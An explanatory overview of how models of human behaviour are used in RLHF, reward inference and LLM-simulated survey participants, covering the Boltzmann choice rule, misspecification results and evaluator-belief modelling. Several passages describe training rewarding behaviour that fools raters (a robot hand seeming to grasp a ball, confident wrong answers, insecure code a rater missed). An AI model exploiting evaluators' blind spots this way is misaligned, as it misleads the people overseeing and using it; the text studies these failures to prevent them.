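# Using Models of Human Behaviour in AI Alignment Research and Social Science

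## What a model of human behaviour is, and where alignment research needs one

A behavioural model is a rule or program that gives the probability of each response a person might make in a described situation. Psychologists built early ones to describe how people tell similar stimuli apart, and transport researchers built others to predict how city dwellers would choose to travel. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, now depends on them too. Nobody knows how to write human values as a set of rules, so developers ask people to judge what AI systems produce and train the systems on those judgements. To interpret those judgements correctly, developers need some assumption about how people judge, choose and err, and a behavioural model makes that assumption explicit.

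*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply suggests an apology, a reason and a new delivery date. The other tells the student to say they are busy and leave the professor to deal with it. A rater, meaning a person whose ratings or comparisons serve as a training signal, reads both and picks the better one. The situation consists of the student's question and the two replies, and the rater has two possible responses. A behavioural model assigns a probability to each response, say 0.88 to picking the polite reply and 0.12 to picking the blunt one. The model uses probabilities because raters disagree with one another and the same rater may choose differently on a second reading. A model that ruled out the blunt reply would be wrong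 whenever a rater picked it.

The description of the situation can cover the person as well as the task. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) represents each observation in a behavioural study as the text shown to the participant, the experimental treatment, the recorded facts about the participant (such as age) and the response. The model has to treat the effects of anything the description omits as chance. For example, if the description omits which reply appeared first on the screen, the model cannot represent a rater who favours whichever reply comes first.

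### Formulas, fitted models and language models

Some behavioural models are formulas from decision theory, the study of how agents choose among options. The analyst supposes that each option has a value to the person, and the formula turns values into probabilities. For two options A and B with values r_A and r_B, the usual formula is

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the polite reply is worth 2 points more than the blunt one, the formula gives it a 0.88 probability of being chosen. If the two are worth the same, the probability is 0.5. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both values changes nothing. This is the two-option case of the Boltzmann choice rule, the assumption that people choose better options more often, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces to work by Luce and Shepard in the 1950s. Such a formula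 is also useful in reverse, because an analyst who has seen what someone chose can estimate what the options were worth to them. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) apply this idea to many kinds of behaviour. They treat demonstrating a task, comparing two outcomes, pushing a robot aside and switching it off all as choices that carry information about what the person wants.

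A statistical model fitted to choice data depends more on the data than a formula does. The analyst collects many choices and estimates how features of the options affect them. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, do this for decisions about allocating kidneys. Their models apply a rule learned from people's comparisons to each feature, then combine the results by a fixed rule. They want the models to follow the steps people take to decide, including the shortcuts, as well as predict the decision. In practice, formulas and fitted models overlap, since a fitted model often takes its final step from decision theory, as theirs can.

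The newest option is a language model that answers as a person would. To create a simulated participant, a researcher gives the model a persona prompt, which describes the kind of person to answer as, followed by a survey question or experimental scenario. A simulated participant built from data about one real person, such as an interview transcript or past survey answers, is called a digital twin. Social scientists were already trying out simulated participants with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. A researcher can estimate the probability of each answer by asking a simulated participant the same question many times and counting the answers.

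A language model can serve as a model of human behaviour without anyone specifying values or features, and it can be applied to any situation that can be described in words. But it is harder to inspect than a decision-theory formula, which an analyst can read and dispute line by line. Hullman and colleagues treat the language model as a black box that takes in text and returns text. The model also returns an answer even when its training gave it no basis for one.

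### How developers train language models on human judgement

Language models are therefore both the systems that developers want to align and stand-ins for the people doing the judging, and their training matters in both roles.

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. The resulting model predicts text but has little tendency to respond to a user. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a large pretrained Llama model the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and calendar facts, much like scraps of web pages. A model with further training gives the name and the dates of the president's two terms,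 then stops.

Instruction tuning is the first part of that further training. The developer still trains the model to predict the next token, but on carefully prepared questions with good answers, so the model learns to respond as a helpful assistant. An assistant's manner is useful in a product, but it may be less useful when a researcher wants the model to answer as an irritable or indifferent member of the public.

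Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the model on a reward learned from people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their picks to train a reward model, usually a language model altered to produce a single score for each answer. In the standard method, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it, the developer assumes that every answer has a hidden value, which raters perceive with some random noise, and looks for the scores that make the observed picks most likely. The penalty for each comparison is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's pick. In the professor example, the penalty is 0.13 when the rater picks the polite reply and 2.13 when the rater picks the blunt one, so repeated blunt picks would soon bring the two scores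 closer together. Finally, the chatbot generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model is thus a model of human behaviour that AI developers use every day. It predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and developers treat that prediction as a measure of quality. Lambert points out that RLHF is now one component of a larger process. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can reward correctness directly. They still rely on human judgement where no such check exists, which includes tone, tact and most questions of value.

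Human ratings become unreliable when the work is too hard for the rater to judge. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, mentions judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. One method is to have a second AI system help the rater. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Each method relies on a person making some smaller, easier judgement well, and whether people can do so is a question about human behaviour.

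### Three jobs for a behavioural model

RLHF already uses models of human behaviour to interpret feedback, often implicitly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in the standard method: that the rater has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the truth. They think these assumptions are reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but doubtful when the question is unfamiliar or depends on values. Suppose a rater picks answer A over answer B three times out of four. The rater might mildly prefer A, have no view at all, or be reacting to the order of presentation. Raters may also understand the instructions differently. When asked which answer is more helpful, one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to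 act on. Their disagreement is then weak evidence about whether they want different things from a chatbot.

A rater's choices also depend on their beliefs about the AI system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers a rater choosing between two routes for an agent such as a robot. The shorter route is best if the agent will act flawlessly after training, but the longer, more cautious one is better if it will make mistakes. A rater who overestimates how well the agent will act will prefer the shorter route and so teach it something unsafe, despite wanting the same thing as a better-informed rater. A developer who sees only the choice, and has no model of the belief behind it, cannot tell whether the rater has misjudged the agent or wants something different.

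Alignment researchers use models in place of people mostly because of cost. Testing an oversight method or a chatbot can take thousands of judgements or conversations, and researchers increasingly get them from a language model acting as the judge, rater or user. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale, while a model's ratings are quick and cheap. But she objects to the common practice of reporting how often the model agrees with human raters and then using the model alone. In her design, the model rates everything, people rate a subsample, and the analysis combines both. Other researchers use human ratings to choose the simulated rater. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) studies whether readers can spot errors in AI answers. It had 19 undergraduates and three language models rate answers drawn from the same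 40 mathematics problems, to find the model settings that came closest to human raters.

Social scientists use models of human behaviour to produce evidence about people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a language model's output as a social simulation when researchers use it as if it were behavioural data from human subjects. The definition excludes asking a model to label documents, or giving it a personality test to learn about the model itself. Hullman and colleagues describe the task formally. Some human process generates the responses in a population, and a hypothesis is a claim about that process, for example that people respond more favourably on average to one wording than to another. A simulation replaces the human process with a language model, but the hypothesis is still about the humans.

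### Good enough for what?

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, a work in the philosophy of science, argues that a model is adequate or inadequate for a purpose, and that adequacy depends on the target, the user, the method and the circumstances together. This is a reason not to rank behavioural models by accuracy and use the best one everywhere. One of her examples is a computer model of storm surges, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Its developers want forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, working in their usual way, to be able to use it to predict whether the water at given places will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. Success at that would not show that the model is adequate for other purposes. Parker also distinguishes success in a single use from reliability across a type of use, since a poor model can be right once by luck.

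If raters tend to favour whichever answer they see first, a simulated judge in an oversight experiment should share that bias, because the experiment studies how human judges go wrong. A reward model should not share it, because an answer's position has nothing to do with its quality, but the developer training the model needs some account of the bias to remove its effect from the data. A social scientist who only wants to know which of two wordings people prefer, and who randomises their order, could use a simulation without the bias, because among real people it would shrink the measured gap between the wordings but not reverse it.

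A model that predicts well can also contain an error that matters for only one of these uses. If raters regularly pick the longer answer, one model might attribute this to a taste for detail and another to mistaking length for effort, yet both could predict the picks equally well. A researcher who needs a stand-in for those raters on similar material could use either model, but a developer deciding what to reward needs to know which explanation is right, because the chatbot should learn to write at length only if the raters value the detail.

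Social scientists use simulations for different purposes. Exploratory research looks for hypotheses worth testing, and a false lead from a simulation wastes some time before a study with real participants exposes it. Confirmatory research tests a stated hypothesis, and its readers expect known limits on how often the method errs. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers cannot establish those limits by showing that a language model resembled people in earlier studies. A simulated participant may therefore be good enough to help design an experiment but not to replace it.

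Modellers do not always aim for realism. Parker observes that they sometimes leave out a process they know to be at work, to see what it contributes. An alignment researcher could similarly use a model of a judge who never errs as a baseline for measuring the damage that human error does.

### People in the place of AI, and AI in the place of people

Oversight research sometimes uses people to stand in for AI systems and sometimes uses AI systems to stand in for people, and the two practices are easy to confuse. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed the first, with people as debaters, because AI systems at the time could not argue in natural language. AISI still recommends human participants where language models cannot yet carry out an oversight method. In the second practice, a language model reads the debate and gives the verdict in place of a human judge.

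Using people in place of AI systems rests on different assumptions from using AI systems in place of people. When people play the debaters before a human judge, the judging is real, but the results may not carry over to AI debaters. A person may give away a lie by hesitating, where an AI system would not, and may miss a misleading argument that an AI system would find. When a language model plays the judge, the debating may be exactly what the researcher wants to study, but the model's verdicts may differ from a person's. It may reject a misleading argument that people accept, or accept one that people reject. Researchers can check this only by comparing the model with human judges, not by adding human debaters. The reasons for the two substitutions also differ. Researchers use people in place of AI systems when the systems are not capable enough, and that need shrinks as the systems improve.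 They use AI systems in place of people to save money and time, which becomes more tempting as the systems improve.

Relying on behavioural models in alignment research raises three questions. Can the models guide this research, given how much they must get right about people? What standards should a simulation meet before researchers act on its results? How can social scientists, who have long experience of measuring what people think and do, work with the machine-learning researchers who build and train the systems?

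## Inferring what people want from their choices and ratings

To infer what people value from what they choose, developers usually rely on the Boltzmann choice rule. Its general form gives the probability that a person picks option a from a set of any size:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b))

R(a) is the value, or reward, of option a to the person, and the sum runs over every option b in the set, including a itself. The number β, called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks better options. When β is 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the person picks the best option almost every time. RLHF uses the two-option form:

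P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

With β set to 1, this is the formula that gave the polite email reply its probability of 0.88.

Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so β times the gap in value is about 1. The inferred gap is then about 1 if the developer assumes β = 1, but about 0.5 if the developer assumes β = 2. The choices determine only the product of β and the gap, so the developer has to get β from somewhere else.

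A wrong β does little harm if all the raters share the same true one, because it scales every inferred gap between options by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for people who make a series of decisions, assuming a wrong β in the Boltzmann rule doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks courses of action. A wrong β does more harm when the raters' true βs differ. If experts choose with β = 2 and novices with β = 1, and the developer assumes 1 for everyone, a real gap of 0.5 looks like 1 when experts rate.

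### Errors that lean one way

The Boltzmann rule treats every departure from the best choice as random, but real mistakes often lean in one direction. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a factual question. One is correct but hedged and is worth 1 to the rater. The other is wrong but confident and is worth 0. The rater cannot check the facts, and a confident tone makes an answer seem 1.5 better than it is. The wrong answer therefore seems worth 1.5 and the correct one 1, so with β = 1 the rater picks the wrong answer about 62% of the time. A developer who fits the Boltzmann rule to these picks, unaware of the effect of tone, infers that the wrong answer is worth 0.5 more than the correct one, when it is actually worth 1 less.

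Collecting more ratings would only make the developer more certain of the wrong figure. Changing β would not help either. If the developer assumed noisier raters and set β to 0.5, the inferred gap would grow to 1 and still favour the wrong answer. Reinforcement learning would then push the chatbot towards confident errors. This mismatch between the assumed model of people and how they behave is called misspecification.

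A model can also be wrong about which options the person was able to consider. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who has no real chance to judge a cheaper package on its merits and buys the flashy one. A robot that does not know this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person picks the best option available to them, but it is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot infers that they want the opposite of what they do want.

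### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching people for longer cannot reveal their biases without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They then suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so a lack of data cannot be the obstacle. The observer's task is to find the planner and reward function that produced the behaviour.

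Too many pairs of planner and reward function fit the observed behaviour, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour regardless. A rater who picks confident answers might want confident answers and choose perfectly, might want nothing and pick out of habit, or might detest confident answers and choose the worst option every time. All these accounts predict the same picks, so no further observation can tell them apart.

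Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. It also matters in practice, because if every reward function remains possible, then whatever an AI system does will be at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome under at least one of them.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find that the principle favours the wrong accounts. Running a planner on its reward function yields the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The absurd accounts need only a few more lines of code than a program that produces the behaviour. One, for example, uses that program to give a reward of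 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

A realistic account needs much more. For instance, people are prone to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of participants' social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that every realistic account is more complex than the absurd ones. They cite disagreement between cultures, and even within one person over time, about which behaviour is rational. Another of their results holds without the conjecture. An observer can take a realistic account, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner pursue the opposite of its reward. The new account predicts the same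 behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, so the observer cannot even use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its reverse.

### What modest assumptions restore

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would let an observer infer the rest.

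The example of the confident answer shows how this could work. Suppose the developer also shows raters pairs of answers written in the same hedged tone, one correct and one wrong, and the raters know enough to pick the correct one 73% of the time. If the developer assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and assumes that a confident tone adds the same amount to any answer, the two sets of comparisons together give a value of 1 for correctness and 1.5 for confidence. The developer cannot tell from the choices whether the 1.5 is a taste that the chatbot should serve or an error that it should not exploit. The developer can settle that by assuming that people asking factual questions do not want a confident tone to mislead them. Most people would accept this assumption, but it is a claim about what people value, and the developer could not have inferred it from any number of comparisons.

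Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in a hand against an opponent. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have judged from his confident play that he is ahead. She acts the same way in both cases, but someone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which goal she has. They would still have to interpret what each step in her reasoning refers to, which is much harder for a brain than for a computer program with labelled variables.

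### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Any model of human behaviour will be partly wrong, so developers need to know how much a small error in it can distort the rewards they infer. Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward function from how someone carries out a task. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares common models and finds that one in which people always act optimally tolerates no misspecification, whereas the Boltzmann rule tolerates many kinds. But Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

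Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic and an optimistic result. They measure the error in the assumed model of human behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The pessimistic result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and who would be likely to produce those recordings, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value.

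The proof works by inventing a person who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. A driver of this kind might strongly favour a steering angle of 3.127 degrees and have no special liking for 3.126. Hong and colleagues think that such people are unlikely to exist, and their optimistic result rules them out by a condition on how behaviour responds to reward. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as some reward rises, it must not become more attractive as the reward rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead them to choose vanilla. The precise condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward varies, by at least some amount c. When both the person and the assumed model satisfy it,

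expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

The average is taken over the situations the person actually encounters. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so under this condition improving the model of the person is worth the effort. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where the condition fails.

If the tone effect in the example of the confident answer were 0.2 instead of 1.5, the modelling error would be small. The developer would infer that the correct answer is worth 0.8 more than the wrong one, which is slightly too low but still ranks them correctly. A chatbot trained on the resulting reward would nevertheless give the confident answer instead of the more accurate one whenever the real difference in quality was below 0.2. A small error in the reward can therefore affect much of the chatbot's behaviour if close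 comparisons are common. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that some environments amplify a small error in the reward into a large difference in results, so they measure error in the reward itself.

Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify a single correct reward if the observer had the right model of the person. This sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, so the optimistic result applies once the developer has chosen roughly the right kind of explanation, but does not help them choose it. The result is also consistent with that of Skalse and Abate, who study what mild misspecification can do, because Hong and colleagues add conditions that exclude the worst cases.

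Whether real people meet those conditions is an empirical matter. Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and also estimated a natural bias from demonstrations by real people. In each case, small divergences did not produce large errors in the reward. This is encouraging for simple control tasks, but the results may not carry over to very different tasks, such as judging whether an essay is fair.

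Some biases are large. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to compare an observer who knew what kind of irrationality a person had with one who always assumed the Boltzmann rule. The wrong assumption harmed the observer's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, one simulated person could plan only a few steps ahead, so they walked to a nearby reward without noticing another further away. An observer using the Boltzmann rule inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one, or more, while an observer who knew about the person's limited planning did not.

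Chan and colleagues also found that a person's irrationality sometimes helps an observer who understands it to infer what the person wants. Under the Boltzmann rule, for example, people err more often when two options are close in value, so their choices reveal the size of the gap as well as which option they prefer. If they always picked the better option, their choices would reveal only the order.

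### Learning biases from data

Because knowing the bias matters so much, it would help if a machine-learning system could discover it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. For training to work, the network had to be a differentiable planner, meaning that small changes to its internal settings produce small, calculable changes in its plans. Such a network only approximates planning, whereas an exact planner computes the best course of action directly.

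Learning how the person plans could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with an approximate one lost much more than this gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need a middle ground between flexible learning and what researchers already know about human biases. This fits with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. Better planning networks than those available in 2019 could reduce part of the difficulty, but they cannot remove the need for some assumption.

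More recent work uses language models to supply knowledge about biases. Horter, Markham and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), give every comparison its own β. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the rater's pick, and estimates the probability D that the pick reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

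where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. When D is well above θ, β is close to 0. The choice rule then predicts a near-even split whatever the rewards are, so the comparison has almost no effect on training.

How much weight a rater's answer should get depends on which answer they picked as well as on the question. In the Linda problem, for example, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more likely because it is a special case of the first. A rater with statistical training might pick the first, and that answer should keep its full weight.

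Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions that tempt people into known biases. They paired a sound answer with a biased one for each question, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Language models trained on these labels in the usual way, with β fixed at any of four values, gave the sound answer about 2% of the time. Training with a separate β for each comparison raised this to 68%, from 42% for the same model before this training. Every fixed value failed, as expected from the confident-answer example, because a single β changes the size of the inferred gaps but not their direction.

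The gains depended on whether the language model could recognise the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the rate of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed-β training. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The model also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it tended to mistake the sound answer for the biased one.

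Horter and colleagues generated the biased labels themselves instead of collecting them from human raters. Their questions also had answers that experts or the dataset's designers considered sound. Many questions about tone, politics or tact have no such answer, and for those the language model's standard for bias would itself be the normative assumption. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a model to overrule people's stated preferences could be paternalistic. They defend the method as limited to situations where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally.

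Another recent approach tries to assume less about how people form judgements. In peer review and many other settings, an evaluator scores several criteria and then gives an overall score. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, show that common assumptions about how evaluators combine the criteria can cause significant problems when wrong. They propose an algorithm that is robust to such errors, and support it with simulations and real data. The algorithm does not address whether evaluators perceive what they are judging correctly.

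### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A rater who prefers a confident wrong answer may believe that it is correct. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) builds a theory around this possibility. It describes an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it good ratings, so training rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the developer had known what the evaluators believed, the same ratings would have been good evidence that they valued grasping.

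The theory describes AI behaviour by its features, which are the things the evaluator cares about. Each feature is present to some degree in what the AI did, and the evaluator places some value on each. The evaluator also has a belief about how far each feature is present, which may be wrong. This gives two sums:

true worth of the behaviour = Σ (actual strength of each feature × its value)

evaluator's rating = Σ (believed strength of each feature × its value)

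The values are the same in both sums. A developer who knows the ratings and the believed strengths can solve the second equation for the values, then put them into the first.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The first three stories each have two features, both of strength 1. The child gives −3 to the story with rule-breaking and a moral lesson, 1 to the one with non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson, and 0 to the scary one with a moral lesson. The fourth story has non-linear storytelling of strength 3 and moral lessons of strength 2, and the child gives it 4. Only one set of values fits all four ratings: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The developer can use these values to predict how much the child would like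 a story that hasn't been written yet.

An evaluator's ratings do not always reveal what the evaluator values. Suppose an evaluator rates four pieces of computer code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Because the evaluator doesn't know the vulnerability is there, the ratings would be the same whether they hated vulnerabilities or loved them. A developer could end up with a reward that fits every rating but favours insecure code. Lang and Forré define the remaining ambiguity as the set of differences in true worth that the ratings do not rule out. It arises when a change in the evaluator's values would alter the worth of something the AI could do without altering any rating.

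Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices, removes the ambiguity because its rating reveals what they think of vulnerabilities. This works even though they still misjudge the other piece. The evaluator can therefore make mistakes, as long as the developer knows what they believed each time. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. They prove that this holds whenever adding and scaling the believed features of the examples can reproduce the actual features of anything the AI could do. In particular, if the AI can commit some kind of fault, the evaluator must at least sometimes believe they have seen it. Prior knowledge about values can make up for missing examples. If the developer knows that a child's liking for scariness is always equal and opposite to their liking for moral lessons, three of the four stories are enough.

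All this requires an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, and nobody has even a full list of the features people use. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with a condition they call covering. A substitute model covers the true one if, for any values the evaluator might hold, it can reproduce both the ratings they would give and the true worth of every behaviour. The substitute may use quite different features. Lang and Forré prove that if it both covers the true model and is complete, a developer can use it to find the correct worth of every behaviour without knowing the true model.

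A more flexible substitute covers more possible evaluators, but it can also leave more ambiguity. In one example, an evaluator watches from below as a hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid, and cannot see whether the hand is in the upper or lower row. The evaluator does not care how the scene is oriented. A substitute that allows a different value for every layout covers this evaluator's model, but it is incomplete because the ratings cannot distinguish layouts that look the same from below. The developer can remove the ambiguity by adding the assumption that mirrored and rotated layouts have equal value.

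To build a substitute in practice, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activity of a large pretrained model. One version of the model would read what the AI actually did. Another would read what the evaluator saw and represent it as the evaluator understands it. The developer would fit a linear formula that predicts the evaluator's ratings from the second version's internal activity, then apply it to the first version's activity. The proposal relies on research suggesting that language models often represent human concepts in a form that a linear formula can extract.

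The hard part is giving the second version the evaluator's blind spots. If the only problem is that the evaluator could not see everything, the same model can serve as both versions, with the second given only what the evaluator saw. If the evaluator also lacks expertise, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, further training it to do so, or using a less capable copy from earlier in its training. But a prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the facts internally, and language models tend to overestimate how rational people are. An early copy may also have different gaps in its knowledge from a human expert.

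Lang and Forré prove their theorems and illustrate them with small invented examples, but they report no experiments. Their guarantee also requires the substitute to cover the evaluator's model exactly. They leave open what happens when it covers the model only approximately, so they do not yet have an equivalent of Hong and colleagues' limit on the effect of small errors. They also assume that evaluators can give each behaviour an accurate numerical rating. The pairwise comparisons used in RLHF determine the ratings only up to an added constant, and the guarantee can then fail for the kind of model they propose to use.

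Lang and Forré consider the model of the evaluator's beliefs the least secure part of the proposal. They suggest starting with artificial evaluators whose features and beliefs the researcher sets, so that the researcher can calculate the ambiguity in advance and check the method's predictions. In a trial with people, researchers would have to ask evaluators both what they thought the AI had done and how good it was, because ratings alone cannot show whether the belief model is right.

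## How a language model is made to answer as a person

Suppose a researcher wants to know how far British adults would trust a chatbot's answer to a question about their health, and tries the question on simulated participants before paying for a survey. The researcher needs a description of the population, which a census or a large existing survey can supply, and draws 1,000 profiles from it. Each mix of age, sex, region and education should turn up about as often as it does in the country. A short program then writes a persona prompt from each profile and adds the question. One of the 1,000 prompts might read:

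> You are a 46-year-old woman. You live in Leeds, left school at 18 and work as a school caretaker. A survey asks: "How much would you trust a chatbot's answer to a question about your health?" A: a great deal. B: a fair amount. C: not very much. D: not at all. Reply with one letter.

A language model's output is a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that after this prompt the model gives 0.10 to A, 0.45 to B, 0.30 to C and 0.05 to D. The remaining 0.10 goes to text that does not answer the question, such as a statement that an AI has no health to worry about. The researcher can ignore that text and divide the other four figures by 0.90, which makes B's share 50%. If the model's provider does not reveal the probabilities, the researcher has to estimate them from repeated answers and decide whether to drop unusable replies or ask again. Finally, the researcher codes A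 to D as 4 to 1, or keeps them as categories, and averages over the 1,000 profiles.

### Choices hidden in the prompt

The model's answer also depends on the temperature, a setting outside the prompt that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely token. The model picks tokens by the same formula as the Boltzmann choice rule, with 1 divided by the temperature in place of β. The simulated caretaker picks B 50% of the time at a temperature of 1, 66% at 0.5, and 100% near 0. Anthis and colleagues found that few studies of simulated participants mention temperature, and they want researchers to test several values. They also accept that the model's probabilities do not directly represent differences between people. A 50% chance of B might reflect a split among women like the caretaker, or they might all give the same answer and the model is only uncertain which.

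Small changes in wording or in the order of options can also greatly change a model's output. The researcher could have left out the caretaker's job, for example, or listed "not at all" first. With "not at all" first, a model that tends to pick the first option would give a lower estimate of public trust. Running the question with several wordings and orders shows how much the estimate depends on them.

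Most researchers use a model that has had instruction tuning, because a base model, which has had only pretraining, may continue the survey text instead of answering it. But Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that base models predict people better. They used Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, the base model gave a higher probability to participants' behaviour than its instruction-tuned, reasoning or vision version did. The average gap for instruction tuning was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

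### The first simulated experiments and surveys

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) generalised this kind of procedure into what they called a Turing Experiment. It tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a study with a whole sample of people, rather than pass for one person as in Alan Turing's original test. A program supplies the participants' details and the experimental condition, and the model completes a written record of what each participant did. For example, one prompt states that a Ms Olson judged whether a sentence was grammatical, quotes the sentence, and ends just before her judgement. To vary the participants, Aher and colleagues changed only the title and surname. Ideally, neither the prompt nor the model's training data contains results from the study, since the model might repeat them.

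They also measured the share of the model's probability that fell on valid answers, which was 0.90 in the health example, and reworded the prompt until that share was close to 1. They ran the full experiment and tested their hypothesis only after this. A researcher who looked at the outcomes earlier could keep rewording the prompt until the expected result appeared.

Aher and colleagues simulated four classic studies and wrote new material for three of them, in case the originals were in the models' training data. The first of the three was the ultimatum game, in which a participant accepts or rejects an offer of money. In the second, participants judge garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", which are grammatical but mislead the reader at first. The third resembled Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells participants to keep giving someone electric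 shocks. The largest model reproduced the human findings in all three.

In the remaining study, on the wisdom of crowds, participants estimated quantities that few people know. With several recent models, including GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer for quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues suspect that the training that makes models more truthful causes this, since earlier models did not seem to show the effect.

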